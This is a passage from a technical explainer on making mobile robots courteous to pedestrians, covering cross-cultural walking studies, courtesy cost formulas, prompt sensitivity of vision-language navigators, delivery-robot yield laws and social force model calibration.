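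Chattaraj, Seyfried and Chakroborty (2009), in *Comparison of Pedestrian Fundamental Diagram Across Cultures*, had people in India walk around a 17.3-metre loop of the same size and shape as one used in an earlier German study. People walking alone moved at nearly the same speed, 1.27 metres per second in India and 1.24 in Germany. When the loop was crowded, the Indian group accepted shorter gaps and kept moving faster. Chattaraj and colleagues suggest a cultural difference, but the Indian group was all male and walked outdoors, while the German group included women.

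Jelić, Appert-Rolland and colleagues (2012), in *Properties of pedestrians walking in line*, repeated the experiment in France with up to 28 people and motion-capture cameras. They found that the French group stood farthest apart when stopped but reacted most sharply at short range. They still call cultural effects "on the whole rather weak", because in all three countries speed changed linearly with distance at gaps below about a metre.

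In *Experimental examination of the alleged influence of cultural differences*, Bilintoh and Zhang (2022) compared Chinese and Ghanaian pedestrians on a 25.7-metre loop and found that the Chinese generally walked faster. With 20 people in the loop, the Chinese walked at 0.65 to 0.69 metres per second and the Ghanaians at 0.51 to 0.62. With 40 people, the ranges were 0.26 to 0.32 and 0.21 to 0.28. Bilintoh and Zhang think culture may be one reason, but they note that the two groups also differed in age.

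The last column of the table gives the walking speed estimated from each fitted line when the person ahead is 0.8 metres away.

| Group | a (metres) | b (seconds) | Speed at 0.8 m (m/s) |
|---|---|---|---|
| India (Chattaraj and colleagues) | 0.22 | 0.89 | 0.65 |
| Germany (Chattaraj and colleagues) | 0.36 | 1.04 | 0.42 |
| France (Jelić and colleagues) | 0.45 | 0.75 | 0.47 |
| China (Bilintoh and Zhang) | 0.29 | 1.04 | 0.49 |
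| Ghana (Bilintoh and Zhang) | 0.31 or 0.36 | 1.14 or 0.95 | 0.43 or 0.47 |

Four of the five groups, all but the Indian one, lie within 0.07 metres per second of each other. Ghana has two entries because Bilintoh and Zhang print two different fits. They report that Ghanaians need significantly more space than Chinese people. The difference easily passes the usual significance test if the 0.36-metre fit is right, but fails it if the 0.31-metre fit is.

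The tests make the difference look more certain than it is, for the same reason as with passing side. Chattaraj and colleagues compared 139 measurements from India with 170 from Germany as if each were independent, but in single file one slow walker holds up everyone behind. When they repeated the Indian experiment on a loop twice as long, they got nearly the same line (intercept 0.25 metres, slope 0.88 seconds), so the measurement is stable. But none of these studies ran several separate groups within each country, so a difference between India and Germany could simply be a difference between two groups of people. The present evidence does not justify giving a robot a different following distance for each country.

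In the French data, Jelić and colleagues found that people hardly react to someone more than 3 metres ahead, adjust their speed a little between 3 and 1.1 metres, and match it closely to the gap below 1.1 metres. If a robot brakes 1 metre ahead of someone, that person therefore has to brake too, while someone 4 metres behind has time to walk around it.

### Who gives way

Passing side and distance show how a meeting ended, but not who gave way. Two people can pass with a comfortable gap because both stepped aside or because only one did. Wenzel and Probst (2025), in *Spotting the Unfriendly Robot*, point out that the usual measures of robot behaviour cannot distinguish these cases. They proposed the Responsibility measure, which gives each party a share of the credit for preventing a predicted collision. Probst, Wenzel and Dasi (2025) extended it in *Responsibility and Engagement*.

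The calculation starts with the distance by which the two would miss each other if both kept going straight, which is the gap at t*. From this comes the conflict at each moment:

C = max(0, 1 − miss distance / (r₁ + r₂)) × N

Here r₁ and r₂ are the radii of the two parties, which Probst and colleagues set at 0.5 metres each. N rises steadily from 0 to 1 over the last 12 seconds before the closest approach, so two people 100 metres apart do not count as in conflict. C is therefore near 1 just before a direct collision, and 0 if the two would miss each other by a metre or more.

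At each step, the program works out what C would have been if one walker had kept the previous velocity. If the actual C is lower, that walker gets credit for the difference. Responsibility is then

R = (sum of the walker's credits) / (all the conflict that built up during the meeting)

Any conflict that neither walker removes counts toward "time", so the shares for the two walkers and time add up to 100%. In simulated head-on meetings, a walker who did all the avoiding scored 100%, and two who avoided each other equally scored 50% each. When neither reacted, they collided and time's share was 100%.

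The measure gives too little credit to people who move early. Suppose two walkers are on a direct collision course and each makes half a metre of room, one 6 seconds before they meet and the other 1 second before. N is 0.5 at the first move and 0.92 at the second, so the credits are 0.25 and 0.46. The early walker gets 35% of the Responsibility and the late one 65%. Probst and colleagues acknowledge this effect. It matters for courtesy because stepping aside early is usually more considerate.

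The result also depends on the chosen radii. In one simulation, a robot overtook a slower walker and was credited with 100% of the collision avoidance. When Probst and colleagues doubled the radii to include personal space, the robot's share fell to 64%, and the other 36% of the conflict was left unresolved. Comparisons between sites must therefore use the same radii. The sites should also be straight stretches of walkway, since the program assumes that people walk straight unless they are avoiding someone, and may count a turn towards a shop door as avoidance.

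In this version a share can't be negative. Probst and colleagues use a separate measure, Engagement, to count movements that make a conflict worse. Stratton and colleagues use a single score that can go below zero, so 0.2 on their scale is not the same as a 20% share.

A low share does not always mean rudeness, because a person overtaken from behind cannot see the robot coming and has no reason to move. Probst and colleagues tested the measure only in simulation, and they say it still needs recordings of real people to show what shares are normal.

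If two pedestrians avoid a collision without anyone else's help, their shares of the avoiding add up to 100%, so the average share is 50% at every site, however considerate or pushy the people are. A robot builder learns more by counting how often one person does nearly all the avoiding, and who that person is. If people with walking frames usually have to move aside for people without them, a robot that copies the site's average pedestrian will make them move aside for it too.

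## Stating what the robot should count as polite

Measurements describe how people at a site behave. A builder still has to decide which of those habits the robot should copy and how much it may inconvenience people. The builder then has to state these decisions precisely enough for a planner to use and a tester to check.

### The eight principles

Francis and colleagues propose eight principles for robots that move among people, based on discussions at a research symposium in 2022.

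| Principle | What it asks of the robot |
|---|---|
| Safety | Do not harm people, other robots or the surroundings |
| Comfort | Do not cause annoyance or stress |
| Legibility | Move so that others can tell what the robot is going to do |
| Politeness | Be respectful and considerate |
| Social competency | Follow local norms, such as the side people pass on |
| Understanding other agents | Predict what others are doing and make allowance for it |
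| Proactivity | Take the initiative to prevent or end a deadlock |
| Contextual appropriateness | Behave properly for the place, the task and the people |

Francis and colleagues divide politeness into a physical part, such as not cutting people off, and a communicative part, such as saying "excuse me". A robot that crosses just in front of a walker may be safe, because it was never going to hit anyone, and legible, if its path showed early on what it would do. It is still impolite, because it made the walker give way. Comfort is harder to separate from politeness. Francis and colleagues define comfort as the absence of annoyance and stress, so it describes the person's state, while politeness describes the robot's conduct. Office workers may stop minding a robot that cuts in once they are used to it, even though the robot is no more considerate than before.

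Needless delay, crowding and startling fall under several of these principles, so a builder cannot make a robot courteous by optimising only the politeness principle.

Francis and colleagues treat the first seven principles as goals that the robot pursues while it travels to its destination. The eighth, context, sets their relative importance. In a formula, context would choose the weights w₁ to w₇:

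total cost = cost of the journey + w₁ × (lack of safety) + … + w₇ × (lack of proactivity)

Their reason is that the same conduct can be right in one situation and wrong in another. A robot that rushes an emergency drug to a doctor should give politeness less weight than one that delivers mail in the same hospital. They list five kinds of context: culture, differences between individuals, the environment, the task, and whether the people present are alone, in a group or in conversation. They give no numbers on culture, and they note that earlier reviews of cultural norms in robotics called for more work.

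Adjusting the weights cannot account for every difference between places, though. A higher weight on local norms makes a robot keep more strictly to the right, but no weight can make it keep left. Likewise, the distance people expect is a number inside the comfort term, so changing that term's weight does not change the distance. A builder who moves a robot from Bonn to Singapore may therefore have to change what the terms measure as well as their weights.

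### A cost for coming too close

The simplest exact rule charges the planner for entering a person's space:

cost = w × max(0, R + r − d)

Here R is the radius of the personal space, r the radius of the robot and d the distance between their centres. Hirose and colleagues set R to 0.45 metres in SACSoN. If r is 0.25 metres, the penalty begins when the centres are 0.70 metres apart.

R. Francis and colleagues put the edge of "intimate" distance at 0.45 metres and the edge of "personal" distance at 1.2 metres. These boundaries go back to the anthropologist Edward Hall, who worked in the 1960s mainly with middle-class Americans from the north-eastern seaboard. A robot that uses them in Osaka or Nicosia is therefore relying on observations from a particular place, even if no camera recorded them.

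The choice of R determines which corridors a robot can use. Suppose the walker and the robot each need 0.25 metres between their centre and the wall. With R at 0.45 metres, they can pass each other without penalty in a corridor 1.2 metres wide (0.25 + 0.70 + 0.25). With R at 1.2 metres, they need 1.95 metres, so in a corridor 1.5 metres wide, a robot with the larger R must either intrude on the walker's space or stay out.

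A robot's behaviour depends on whether its planner treats the distance it should keep from people as a cost or a limit. *Vision-Language Models for Deployable Social Robot Navigation* (Cai, Yamasaki and Xiao, 2026) describes a planner that uses both a social cost with an adjustable weight and a minimum distance that no path may break. A robot that treats 1.2 metres as the minimum will freeze in a corridor where it can't keep that distance, while one that treats it as a cost will go through, more or less readily depending on the weight. It usually makes sense to set a short limit for safety and a longer distance, treated as a cost, for courtesy.

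The typical failure of a rule based on distance is that it ignores delay. A robot that waits in a doorway 2 metres from the nearest person receives no penalty, even though nobody can get through.

### The extra cost to the other person

A courtesy cost addresses delay directly. Sun, Zhan and colleagues (2018), in *Courteous Autonomous Cars*, proposed one for self-driving cars, and it carries over to walkways:

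total = robot's own cost + λ × max(0, person's cost with this plan − person's cost in the alternative)

The person's cost combines terms such as lost speed, jerky movement and closeness to others. For each plan, the robot predicts the person's best response and calculates the cost of that response to the person. The weight λ sets how much this cost counts when the robot chooses a plan. In simulated lane changes, a higher λ made the robot car leave a larger gap in front of the human driver, or merge behind if the human was driving fast enough.

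The formula needs an alternative to compare with, and Sun and colleagues tried three: the robot is absent, the robot does everything it can to help, or the robot carries on as before. Consider a person and a robot heading for the same doorway. The person would take 10.0 seconds to get through alone, 10.3 seconds if the robot waits (because it still takes up some room), and 11.2 seconds if the robot goes first. The table counts only the person's time and replaces the helpful robot with one that waits.

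| Alternative | Person's time in it | Cost of waiting | Cost of going first |
|---|---|---|---|
| The robot is absent | 10.0 s | 0.3 s | 1.2 s |
| The robot waits | 10.3 s | 0 | 0.9 s |
| The robot carries on and goes first | 11.2 s | 0 | 0 |

Suppose a hospital's rule is that the robot may delay nobody by more than a second. The people in the corridor have the same experience however delay is measured, but going first breaks the rule if their time is compared with how long they would take with no robot there, and satisfies it if the comparison is with how long they would take if the robot waited.

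A planner that minimises the weighted total is less sensitive to this choice. In both of the first two rows, the figure for going first is 0.9 seconds higher than the figure for waiting, because changing the alternative shifts both equally, so the planner makes the same decision. The alternative affects its decision only where the formula cuts negative values off at zero, as in the third row, where a robot already on course to go first incurs no penalty for doing so.

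Sun and colleagues found this pattern in a simulation where a human driver wanted to turn right and a robot car came straight on from the left. The robot braked when they compared it with an absent or a helpful car, but went first when they compared it with a car that kept its speed. That last comparison is a poor choice for a walkway because it rewards a robot for having been pushy a moment earlier.

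They argue that penalizing the robot for the person's whole cost, without subtracting the cost in an alternative, could make it too timid, because the penalty would include trouble it had not caused. In a meeting of two, that argument applies only to the third alternative. A person will hardly ever do better with a robot there than with an empty corridor, so the cut-off at zero almost never applies, and the planner picks the same path as if it had counted the whole cost. The cut-off has a separate justification. People mind losses more than they value gains, so a robot should earn no bonus for leaving someone better off than in the alternative.

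The recording location affects both λ and the list of things the person is assumed to mind. Sun and colleagues estimated both from 153 lane changes filmed on Interstate 80 near Emeryville, California. They fitted the weights to 100 lane changes and tested them on the other 53. In the test, paths planned with the courtesy term were closer to the real ones than paths planned without it. The drivers may have been considerate, or they may have left larger gaps to avoid being hit from behind. Sun and colleagues also warn that weights learned from human drivers describe those drivers and may not be what people want from a robot.

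On a walkway, the list of costs needs at least as much attention as λ. Stopping delays most people by a second or so. For someone with a walking frame, the effort of setting off again may matter more than the delay, and a formula that counts only time omits that effort.

Robots typically fail by being courteous to one person at the expense of others. In one simulation, the robot car was courteous only to the human driver, and when the courtesy weight λ was high enough, it backed up to block a third car until the human driver had passed. A delivery robot with the same formula might hold up four people at a crossing to avoid inconveniencing a fifth.

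### How far people depart from their path

SACSoN applies a similar idea to people's paths instead of their costs. Hirose and colleagues define counterfactual perturbation as the difference between what a person does and what they would have done if the robot had not intruded. Since nobody can observe the second, a predictor supplies it:

perturbation = average over the next 8 steps of |path if the robot moves − path if it stops|²

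Hirose and colleagues first train the predictor on the recent paths of the person and the robot, together with the robot's future path. Then they freeze it and train the controller, which turns camera images into speed and steering commands. For each training example, they run the predictor twice, once with the controller's planned movement and once with zeros, which represent a stationary robot. The difference between the two forecasts is the perturbation. They then work backwards through the predictor to find how to change the commands to reduce it. They do this only for the nearest moving person in each example. In use, the controller works directly from images, without a separate step to detect people or predict their paths.

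They tested three controllers in fifteen runs each, spread over three real environments.

| Controller | Runs that reached the goal | Collisions with pedestrians | Time in personal space |
|---|---|---|---|
| No courtesy terms | 12 | 20 | 85.2 s |
| Courtesy terms, trained on recordings where the robot did not seek people out | 10 | 8 | 84.9 s |
| Courtesy terms, trained on recordings where it did | 15 | 1 | 57.6 s |

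The 17 raters, who did not know which controller was running, also gave the third controller the best average on all four questions. Both the objective and the recordings clearly helped. It is less clear how much of the gain came from counterfactual perturbation, because the first controller also lacked the personal-space penalty. In the fifteen runs, Hirose and colleagues asked the pedestrians to walk around the robot so that each controller would face similar encounters. People going about their own errands may behave differently.

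As printed, the formula for the personal-space penalty takes the smallest intrusion over the eight steps, so a path that stays inside someone's space for seven steps and leaves it on the eighth receives no penalty. The formula is worth checking against the code before reuse.

Here the choice of alternative matters even without a cut-off, because the formula squares the difference. Suppose the doorway delays are squared in the same way and waiting adds a penalty of 1.0 for the robot. Compared with an absent robot, going first has a penalty of 1.44 (1.2²) and waiting has a penalty of 1.09 (0.3² + 1.0), so the robot waits. Compared with a stopped robot, going first has a penalty of 0.81 (0.9²) and waiting has a penalty of 1.0, so the robot goes first. Hirose and colleagues chose the stopped robot for simplicity and mention the absent one as a possibility. The two alternatives are nearly the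 same in a wide hall, but in a narrow corridor a stopped robot forces people to squeeze past, which the formula counts as no disturbance.

The assumption about place is in the predictor, which was trained on how people in a few university offices react to a robot. If people elsewhere step aside for any machine, even a stationary one, a predictor trained there would forecast nearly the same path for a person whether the robot moves or stands still. A pushy robot would then seem to disturb nobody.

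The same weakness affects people who cannot react. A blind pedestrian who has not noticed the robot walks straight on, and a person who struggles to steer a walking frame may do the same. Their paths hardly change, so the perturbation is close to zero however rudely the robot behaves. Courtesy towards them depends entirely on the personal-space penalty, so its radius matters more than the method's name suggests.

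### Preferences learned from ratings

Instead of writing a formula for politeness, a builder can ask people. Raters compare two robot movements and say which is more polite, and a program gives each movement a score s so that

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(s_A − s_B))

fits their answers as closely as possible. A model then learns to predict the score from things like distance, speed and delay, and the planner favours movements with high scores. (Testers can use learned scores too, to grade a finished robot.) The method can pick up aspects of courtesy that nobody thought to write down, and Francis and colleagues note that judging politeness often requires people.

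The formula gives each movement a single score, as if all raters had the same idea of politeness. Suppose that 70 students and 30 hospital patients compare a brisk movement with a slow one. If 80% of the students and 20% of the patients prefer the brisk one, it wins 62% of the votes and scores 0.49 higher than the slow one. The planner will choose the brisk movement for everybody, including the patients, most of whom preferred the slow one. Fitting separate scores for each group shows the disagreement, but somebody still has to decide which group's scores to use in a corridor they share.

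Familiarity with robots also changes what people accept. Participants at the 2022 symposium reported that people new to robots forgave fewer errors than robotics researchers, and that the staff who looked after robots every day forgave the most. Francis and colleagues say these anecdotes agree with studies of computer skill and familiarity with robots. A company that asks its own engineers to rate its robot will probably get higher scores than people new to robots would give.

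The typical failure occurs when the planner finds movements that the raters never saw. If the raters always preferred the slower robot in the clips they compared, the model may give its highest score to a robot that barely moves.

### Written instructions

A vision-language model takes images and text and produces text. A builder can give it the view from the robot's camera, tell it in ordinary words to be polite, and ask what the robot should do next. This is the easiest specification to write because nobody has to choose a radius or a weight, but it is also the hardest to check.

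Xiao and Yamasaki (2026), in *Probing Prompt Design for Socially Compliant Robot Navigation with Vision Language Models*, tested how much the wording of the instructions matters. The models saw a picture from a robot's viewpoint and chose an action, which counted as correct if it matched the annotators' choice. GPT-4o, a general model from 2024, had six options, such as "Forward Left" and "Stop". The basic instruction told the models to understand human behaviour and plan "safe, smooth, and socially appropriate paths". Nine variants also asked the model to compete against humans, other AI systems or its own past self, and some of these asked it to explain its perception or reasoning.

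| Instruction to GPT-4o | Correct on the SNEI dataset (of 60) | Correct on the MUSON dataset (of 160) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 33 | 85 |
| Basic instruction | 30 | 80 |
| Basic, plus explain the reasoning and compete against humans | 38 | 90 |

Asking for socially appropriate behaviour made the answers slightly worse than giving no instruction. The differences amount to only a few pictures, and the last row is the best of nine variants, so part of its lead is probably luck. Results varied more for small models that Xiao and Yamasaki had trained further on each dataset. One got 27 of the 60 SNEI pictures right without an instruction, 16 when told to compete against humans, and 30 when told to explain its perception and reasoning and compete against its past self. Newer large models may be steadier than GPT-4o, but many robots use small models because they run faster.

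None of these additions is about manners. If a phrase about competition can still change whether a robot stops for somebody, a builder cannot tell from the prompt what the robot will do. That is a good reason not to treat a prompt as a specification, and each change of wording or model calls for a new test.

The assumption about place is in the word "appropriate". The model's interpretation of it comes from training data whose origin the builder usually cannot trace, and the benchmark's comes from its annotators, of whom SNEI had four. No variant named a country, a building or a passing side, so the study does not show whether an instruction like "you are in a hospital in Osaka, keep left" would work.

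These models are also too slow to steer the robot directly. According to Cai and colleagues, they take between a few hundred milliseconds and several seconds to answer, while steering should update about ten times a second or more. A robot and a pedestrian approaching each other at a combined 2.5 metres per second cover 5 metres during a two-second answer. The usual solution is to let the language model set subgoals, cost weights or limits from time to time, while an ordinary planner steers using the latest values. This turns the instruction to be polite into numbers that a builder can log and check for whether they suit the site.

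### What the law requires

Legislators specify courtesy too, mostly by requiring robots to yield, and several US states use nearly the same sentence to do so. The New Hampshire General Court's *Personal Delivery Devices and Mobile Carriers* gives a robot on a pavement or crossing the rights and duties of a pedestrian, except that it must yield to pedestrians and must not unreasonably interfere with them. The West Virginia Legislature's *Rules for personal delivery devices and mobile carriers* repeats this almost word for word, and Miami-Dade County cites a Florida statute to the same effect. West Virginia's version defines hazardous materials by reference to "RSA 259:40", a New Hampshire statute, so legal rules about courtesy, like datasets, are evidently reused away from where they originated.

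Other states differ in who has priority over the robot. The Texas Legislature's *Devices Subject to Pedestrian Laws* requires robots to yield to all other traffic, while the Washington State Legislature's *Sidewalks, crosswalks* requires them to yield to pedestrians and bicycles. The Georgia General Assembly's *House Bill 986* keeps a duty to yield to "persons traveling on foot" and raises the speed limit on pavements from 4 to 7 miles per hour. The governor signed it on 11 May 2026, according to BillSponsor's *Georgia House Bill 986* (2026).

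| State | The robot must yield to | Top speed on pavements |
|---|---|---|
| Washington | Pedestrians and bicycles | 6 mph (2.7 m/s) |
| Georgia | People on foot | 7 mph (3.1 m/s) |
| Texas | All other traffic, including pedestrians | 10 mph (4.5 m/s); cities may lower it to 7 |
| West Virginia | Pedestrians | 12 mph (5.4 m/s) |

The Washington State Legislature includes a speed limit of 6 miles per hour in its definition of a delivery robot, and the Iowa Legislature's *Areas of operation* (2023) sets the same limit. That is about twice normal walking speed, so a robot can stay within the limit and still alarm people it passes.

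Small differences in legal wording can decide whom a robot must yield to. Texas counts people in wheelchairs as pedestrians. In Georgia's bill, the duty to yield mentions only people on foot, while the next sentence, on warning sounds, lists people in wheelchairs separately. Other parts of Georgia's code may extend the duty to wheelchair users, but a builder should make the robot yield to them either way.

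Georgia's measurable rules also fit courtesy poorly. The robot must make a sound when it comes within six feet (1.8 metres) of someone. If it is moving at the top speed towards a person walking at 1.3 metres per second, they meet 0.4 seconds later, so the sound is more likely to startle than to warn. On a busy pavement, a robot that follows the rule would sound almost continuously. On crossings, it must travel at no less than 3.5 feet (1.07 metres) per second, so it cannot legally follow a person with a walking frame who crosses at half that speed.

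Outside the United States, Japan's Road Traffic Act has allowed small remotely operated robots on pavements since April 2023. Their speed limit is 6 kilometres per hour (1.7 metres per second), much closer to walking pace, and they must give way when they would obstruct a pedestrian. South Korea, which changed its law the same year, allows outdoor robots that have passed a safety certification, treats them as pedestrians, and forbids operators to endanger or obstruct others. Russia's government set common requirements in September 2026 that oblige delivery robots to give way (Сазонов, 2026, *Вкалывают роботы*). According to *States Should Learn from China on Sidewalk Delivery Robots* (Clemens, 2026), Beijing's standards are far more detailed than those most US states have considered.

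The International Organization for Standardization is developing ISO 4448, a series of documents on what it calls public-area mobile robots. The first part, from 2024, is a technical report, which gives information but sets no requirements. A builder should check which later parts have appeared before promising a customer that a robot complies with ISO 4448.

### What "yield" leaves open

The robot that goes through the doorway first delays the person by about a second and touches nobody. Whether it has yielded depends on the purpose of yielding, and the US provisions on delivery robots quoted above do not define "yield". The City of Mercer Island's *Emerging from alley, driveway, or building* requires drivers to yield to pedestrians and delivery robots "as may be necessary to avoid collision". The robot at the doorway meets that standard, but it probably does not meet Japan's standard of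 not obstructing people.

They also do not specify the distance at which a robot must begin to slow down, or whether stopping is enough. The Miami Herald reported that a commissioner in Coral Gables, Florida, complained to colleagues that delivery robots "do not yield to pedestrians", block narrow pavements and keep to the middle of wide ones. A stopped robot still obstructs a wheelchair user who cannot get around it, though its operator might say it has yielded.

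Some cities have added rules that an inspector can check. The City of Auburn requires 50 feet between robots on the same crossing or the same side of a road. One city in the Miami area forbids robots to stand idle on a pavement for more than 30 minutes, according to Miami Today. Neither rule covers the few seconds in which two parties settle who goes first. States also limit what cities can do. West Virginia bars them from restricting a robot's hours or zones, and the Louisiana Legislature's *Act 437 (HB 606)* (2026) replaced their power to prohibit robots with a power to regulate them. According to Miami Today's *Cost barriers bury food delivery robot regulations* (2026), Miami-Dade's plan to regulate delivery robots would have cost more than it raised in fees, which county code does not allow.

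So the builder has to complete the definition. For one hospital corridor, it might require the robot to begin slowing at least 3 seconds before the predicted closest approach, pass at least 0.8 metres from the person, delay nobody by more than half a second compared with their trip if the robot were absent, and never wait in a doorway. These numbers are only examples. The real ones should come from recordings of that corridor and from the people who use it. Each requirement can be tested, and the one on delay specifies what the delay is measured against.

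### Whether people should always go first

All these laws give people priority over robots. The World Economic Forum's *How robots and humans can safely share public spaces*, published in September 2025, calls this approach inadequate, though the views are the author's, not the Forum's. The article's examples are an automated wheelchair carrying a passenger through an airport, a robot bringing emergency supplies to a cardiac patient, a robotic guide dog and a police robot on its way to an incident. If such machines always gave way, the people who depend on them would wait behind people with no urgent need.

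Some of these examples do not require priority for robots. The passenger in the automated wheelchair is a person, and the law can count them as a pedestrian, as Texas does for people who operate motorised mobility devices. The same applies to a blind person with a robotic guide dog. Emergencies are a real exception. In a hospital, staff can recognise the emergency robot and know why it is in a hurry, so the hospital can make a local rule for it.

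On a public pavement, strangers would have to recognise which robots have priority. The Forum's article suggests coloured markings, soft chirps and phone alerts, but it also raises strong objections to its own proposal. A delivery company could exaggerate the urgency of its parcels, and passers-by could not check. Customers who pay more might get robots that push past everyone else. Disabled people, who already find pavements difficult, could face an extra burden.

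These objections are good reasons to keep human priority as the default in public places. People can rely on it without knowing what a robot carries, and it protects those who cannot step aside quickly. With this default, the company that chose to put the robot there also bears the delay. The main drawback is that robots move more slowly and may freeze in dense crowds. That seems acceptable for lunch deliveries, but for medicine it may be a reason to choose another route or send a person.

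The default still needs a rule for when people decline their priority. Two pedestrians at a door often settle who goes first with a nod, and someone may well stop and wave the robot through. If the robot keeps waiting because its specification gives people priority, it delays both itself and the person. Francis and colleagues' principle of proactivity is useful here. The robot can offer to wait, but it should go if the person has clearly stopped to let it pass.

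## Fitting a social force model to the people of one place

Engineers can fit a social force model to the tracks of pedestrians at one site, and a robot can then use it to predict how people will move or to steer. The model goes back to Helbing and Molnár's *Social force model for pedestrian dynamics* (1995). The forces stand for a person's motivation to speed up, brake or turn, rather than physical pushes, and their sum gives the person's acceleration.

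### The terms of the equation

A common later form of the model is

acceleration = (v₀e − v) / τ + sum over other people of (w × A × exp(−d/B) × n)

with similar pushes from walls. The first term is the pull towards a desired velocity. Here v₀ is the speed the person would like to walk at, e the direction of the goal, v the present velocity and τ the time the person takes to get back to the desired velocity. Helbing and Molnár used an average v₀ of 1.34 metres per second and a τ of 0.5 seconds. They note that a smaller τ makes walkers more aggressive.

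The second term is the repulsion from other people. The distance to the other person is d, and n points from that person towards the walker. The weight w depends on the angle φ between the walking direction and the other person:

w = λ + (1 − λ) × (1 + cos φ) / 2

It equals 1 for someone straight ahead and λ for someone directly behind.

All three parameters affect the robot's courtesy. A, in metres per second squared, sets how hard the robot brakes or swerves. B, in metres, sets how quickly the repulsion fades with distance, and so how early the robot starts to make room. λ sets how much the robot reacts to people behind it. With λ at 0.1, it hardly moves over for someone who wants to overtake.

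Suppose engineers fit the model at two sites and get an A of 2 m/s² at both, but a B of 0.3 metres at the first and 0.6 metres at the second. If avoidance becomes noticeable at 0.2 m/s², it starts at the distance d where 2 × exp(−d/B) = 0.2, which gives d = B × ln 10, or about 2.3 times B. A robot using the first site's values therefore starts to avoid a person ahead at 0.69 metres, and a robot using the second site's values starts at 1.38 metres.

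Both robots react late. At a combined approach speed of 2.5 metres per second, a gap of 1.38 metres closes in about half a second. Neither robot would stop for someone straight ahead, because with Helbing and Molnár's desired speed and τ, the pull towards the goal on a stationary walker is 2.7 m/s², more than the repulsion can reach when A is 2. A robot that steers by such a model therefore needs a separate safety limit.

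### Calibration on recorded tracks

Helbing and Molnár chose values that were compatible with observations, but did not fit them to a particular place. Johansson, Helbing and Shukla (2008), in *Specification of a Microscopic Pedestrian Model by Evolutionary Adjustment*, fitted the parameters to video. Their procedure has five steps:

1. Pick a moment in the recording and note everyone's position and velocity.
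2. Choose one walker. Take the highest speed in that person's track as the desired speed and the end of the track as the goal.
3. Simulate this walker for 1.5 seconds while everyone else repeats their recorded movements.
4. Measure how far the simulated walker ends up from the real one, and divide by the distance the real one covered.
5. Repeat this for every walker and several starting times. The average error is the score for that set of parameters.

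An evolutionary algorithm then searches for better values. In each of many rounds, it keeps the sets with the lowest errors, changes them slightly at random and scores them again.

The procedure makes the task easier than a robot's because it takes each person's goal from the end of the recorded track, which a robot would not have seen yet. The other people replay their recorded paths and never respond to the simulated walker. The score therefore measures how well the model reproduces one person's reaction, but not whether two simulated people would share the effort of avoiding each other, as real people do.

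Johansson and colleagues used three recordings from Budapest and Stuttgart: the area around two escalators, a shopping mall in Budapest, and an experiment in which students crossed paths. They compared several forms of repulsion. The circular form, given above, depends only on distance and direction. The best elliptical form also depends on how fast two people approach each other. With a look-ahead of half a second, it treats two people who are 2 metres apart and closing at 2.5 metres per second roughly as if they were 1.2 metres apart. If they walk in the same direction at the same speed, the distance stays at 2 metres.

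| Form of repulsion | A (m/s²) | B (metres) | λ | Average error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (constant velocity) | 0 | – | – | 66% |
| Circular | 0.42 ± 0.26 | 1.65 ± 1.01 | 0.12 ± 0.07 | 60% |
| Elliptical | 0.04 ± 0.01 | 3.22 ± 0.67 | 0.06 ± 0.04 | 39% |

Johansson and colleagues concluded that the circular form did almost as well as more complicated ones, and used it for large simulations because it is faster. Helbing and Johansson (2013), in *Pedestrian, Crowd, and Evacuation Dynamics*, present the same fits but conclude that a good model needs forces that depend on velocity. The fits support the later conclusion, since the circular form barely improves on assuming that people never react to each other, while the elliptical form cuts the error by two-fifths. In the least crowded video, its error was only about 10%.

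Johansson and colleagues calculated these averages from only the middle 30% of the errors, to exclude untypical behaviour. The errors for somebody with a walking frame, or for a child who darts across the hall, could easily fall outside that range. A builder who copies the procedure should also calculate the error for such people separately, since a low average doesn't show that the model fits them.

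For each video, many combinations of A and B fit almost equally well, so Johansson and colleagues picked values that worked for all three. A second way of fitting the circular force gave an A of 0.53 and a B of 1.0 metre. That B is 40% smaller than the one in the table, yet at a distance of 1 metre the two versions give similar accelerations, 0.20 and 0.23 m/s². A difference that large in B between two sites would therefore be weak evidence that their people behave differently.

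Johansson and colleagues advise care in transferring a calibration from one place to another. Besides cultural habits, they list body size, age, disability, luggage, alcohol, mobile phones and the purpose of the trip as possible influences, and the fitted parameters reflect the combined effect of all of these.

### Why one parameter is not one habit

Kretz, Lohmiller and Sukennik (2018), in *Some Indications on how to Calibrate the Social Force Model*, object that most of the model's parameters have no direct meaning. One parameter affects many aspects of walking, and one aspect depends on several parameters. In the example of the two robots, doubling A from 2 to 4 m/s² at the first site moves the start of avoidance from 0.69 to 0.90 metres. Raising B from 0.3 to 0.39 metres has the same effect. An engineer who knows only that people start to avoid each other at 0.90 metres cannot tell which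 parameter to change.

Kretz and colleagues propose starting from things that anyone can measure in a queue: how fast people walk when nothing is in their way, how closely they stand, and how many pass per second once the queue moves. In a long single-file queue, people stand still where the pull forwards balances the repulsion from their neighbours. This gives a standing distance of

d = B × ln α, with α = (1 − λ) × A × τ / v₀

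The flow of people when the queue starts moving also depends only on B, α and v₀, so the measurements determine B and α, but not A, λ and τ separately. For a free speed of 1.25 metres per second, two people per metre and a flow of 0.8 people per second, Kretz and colleagues calculate that B is 0.49 metres and α is 2.75.

They tested this by simulating a queue of 1,000 people with four combinations of A, λ and τ that give the same α. All four produced the expected flow of 0.8 people per second, but the density was between 1.71 and 1.92 people per metre instead of the expected 2. The values of τ ranged from 0.15 to 0.4 seconds, so walkers who queue almost identically could differ considerably in how quickly they regain speed after giving way to someone.

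The formulas work less well where people can walk side by side. On a strip 4 metres wide, Kretz and colleagues aimed for 5.4 people per square metre and got 1.4. Adjusting the parameters by hand raised this to about 4.5. They recommend using the formulas as a guide to which way to change B and α, then running more simulations. They say the remaining parameters need data from crossing and two-way flows.

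For a robot, two-way flow matters more than queueing. A builder can simulate head-on meetings with each fitted model and compare the results with the gaps and starting distances measured at that site, instead of comparing values of A and B between sites. The fairest test uses tracks from days left out of the calibration.

### Adding a passing side

Fitting A, B and λ cannot make the model reproduce a preference for passing on one side. The repulsion acts along the line between two people, so it pushes a walker to the right if the other person is slightly to the left, and equally hard the other way if they are slightly to the right. If they are exactly ahead, the force has no sideways part, and Helbing and Molnár leave the choice to a random term. Simulated walkers therefore pass on either side equally often, even if everyone in the recordings kept right.

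Moussaïd and colleagues measured how pedestrians affect each other's movement in a hospital corridor in Bordeaux, France. Forty people aged 18 to 30 walked along it alone, then past someone standing still, then towards someone coming the other way. The researchers subtracted the pull towards the goal and the push from the walls to isolate the effect of the other person. People mostly turned when the other person was off to one side, and slowed down when that person was straight ahead and they had to choose which side to pass on.

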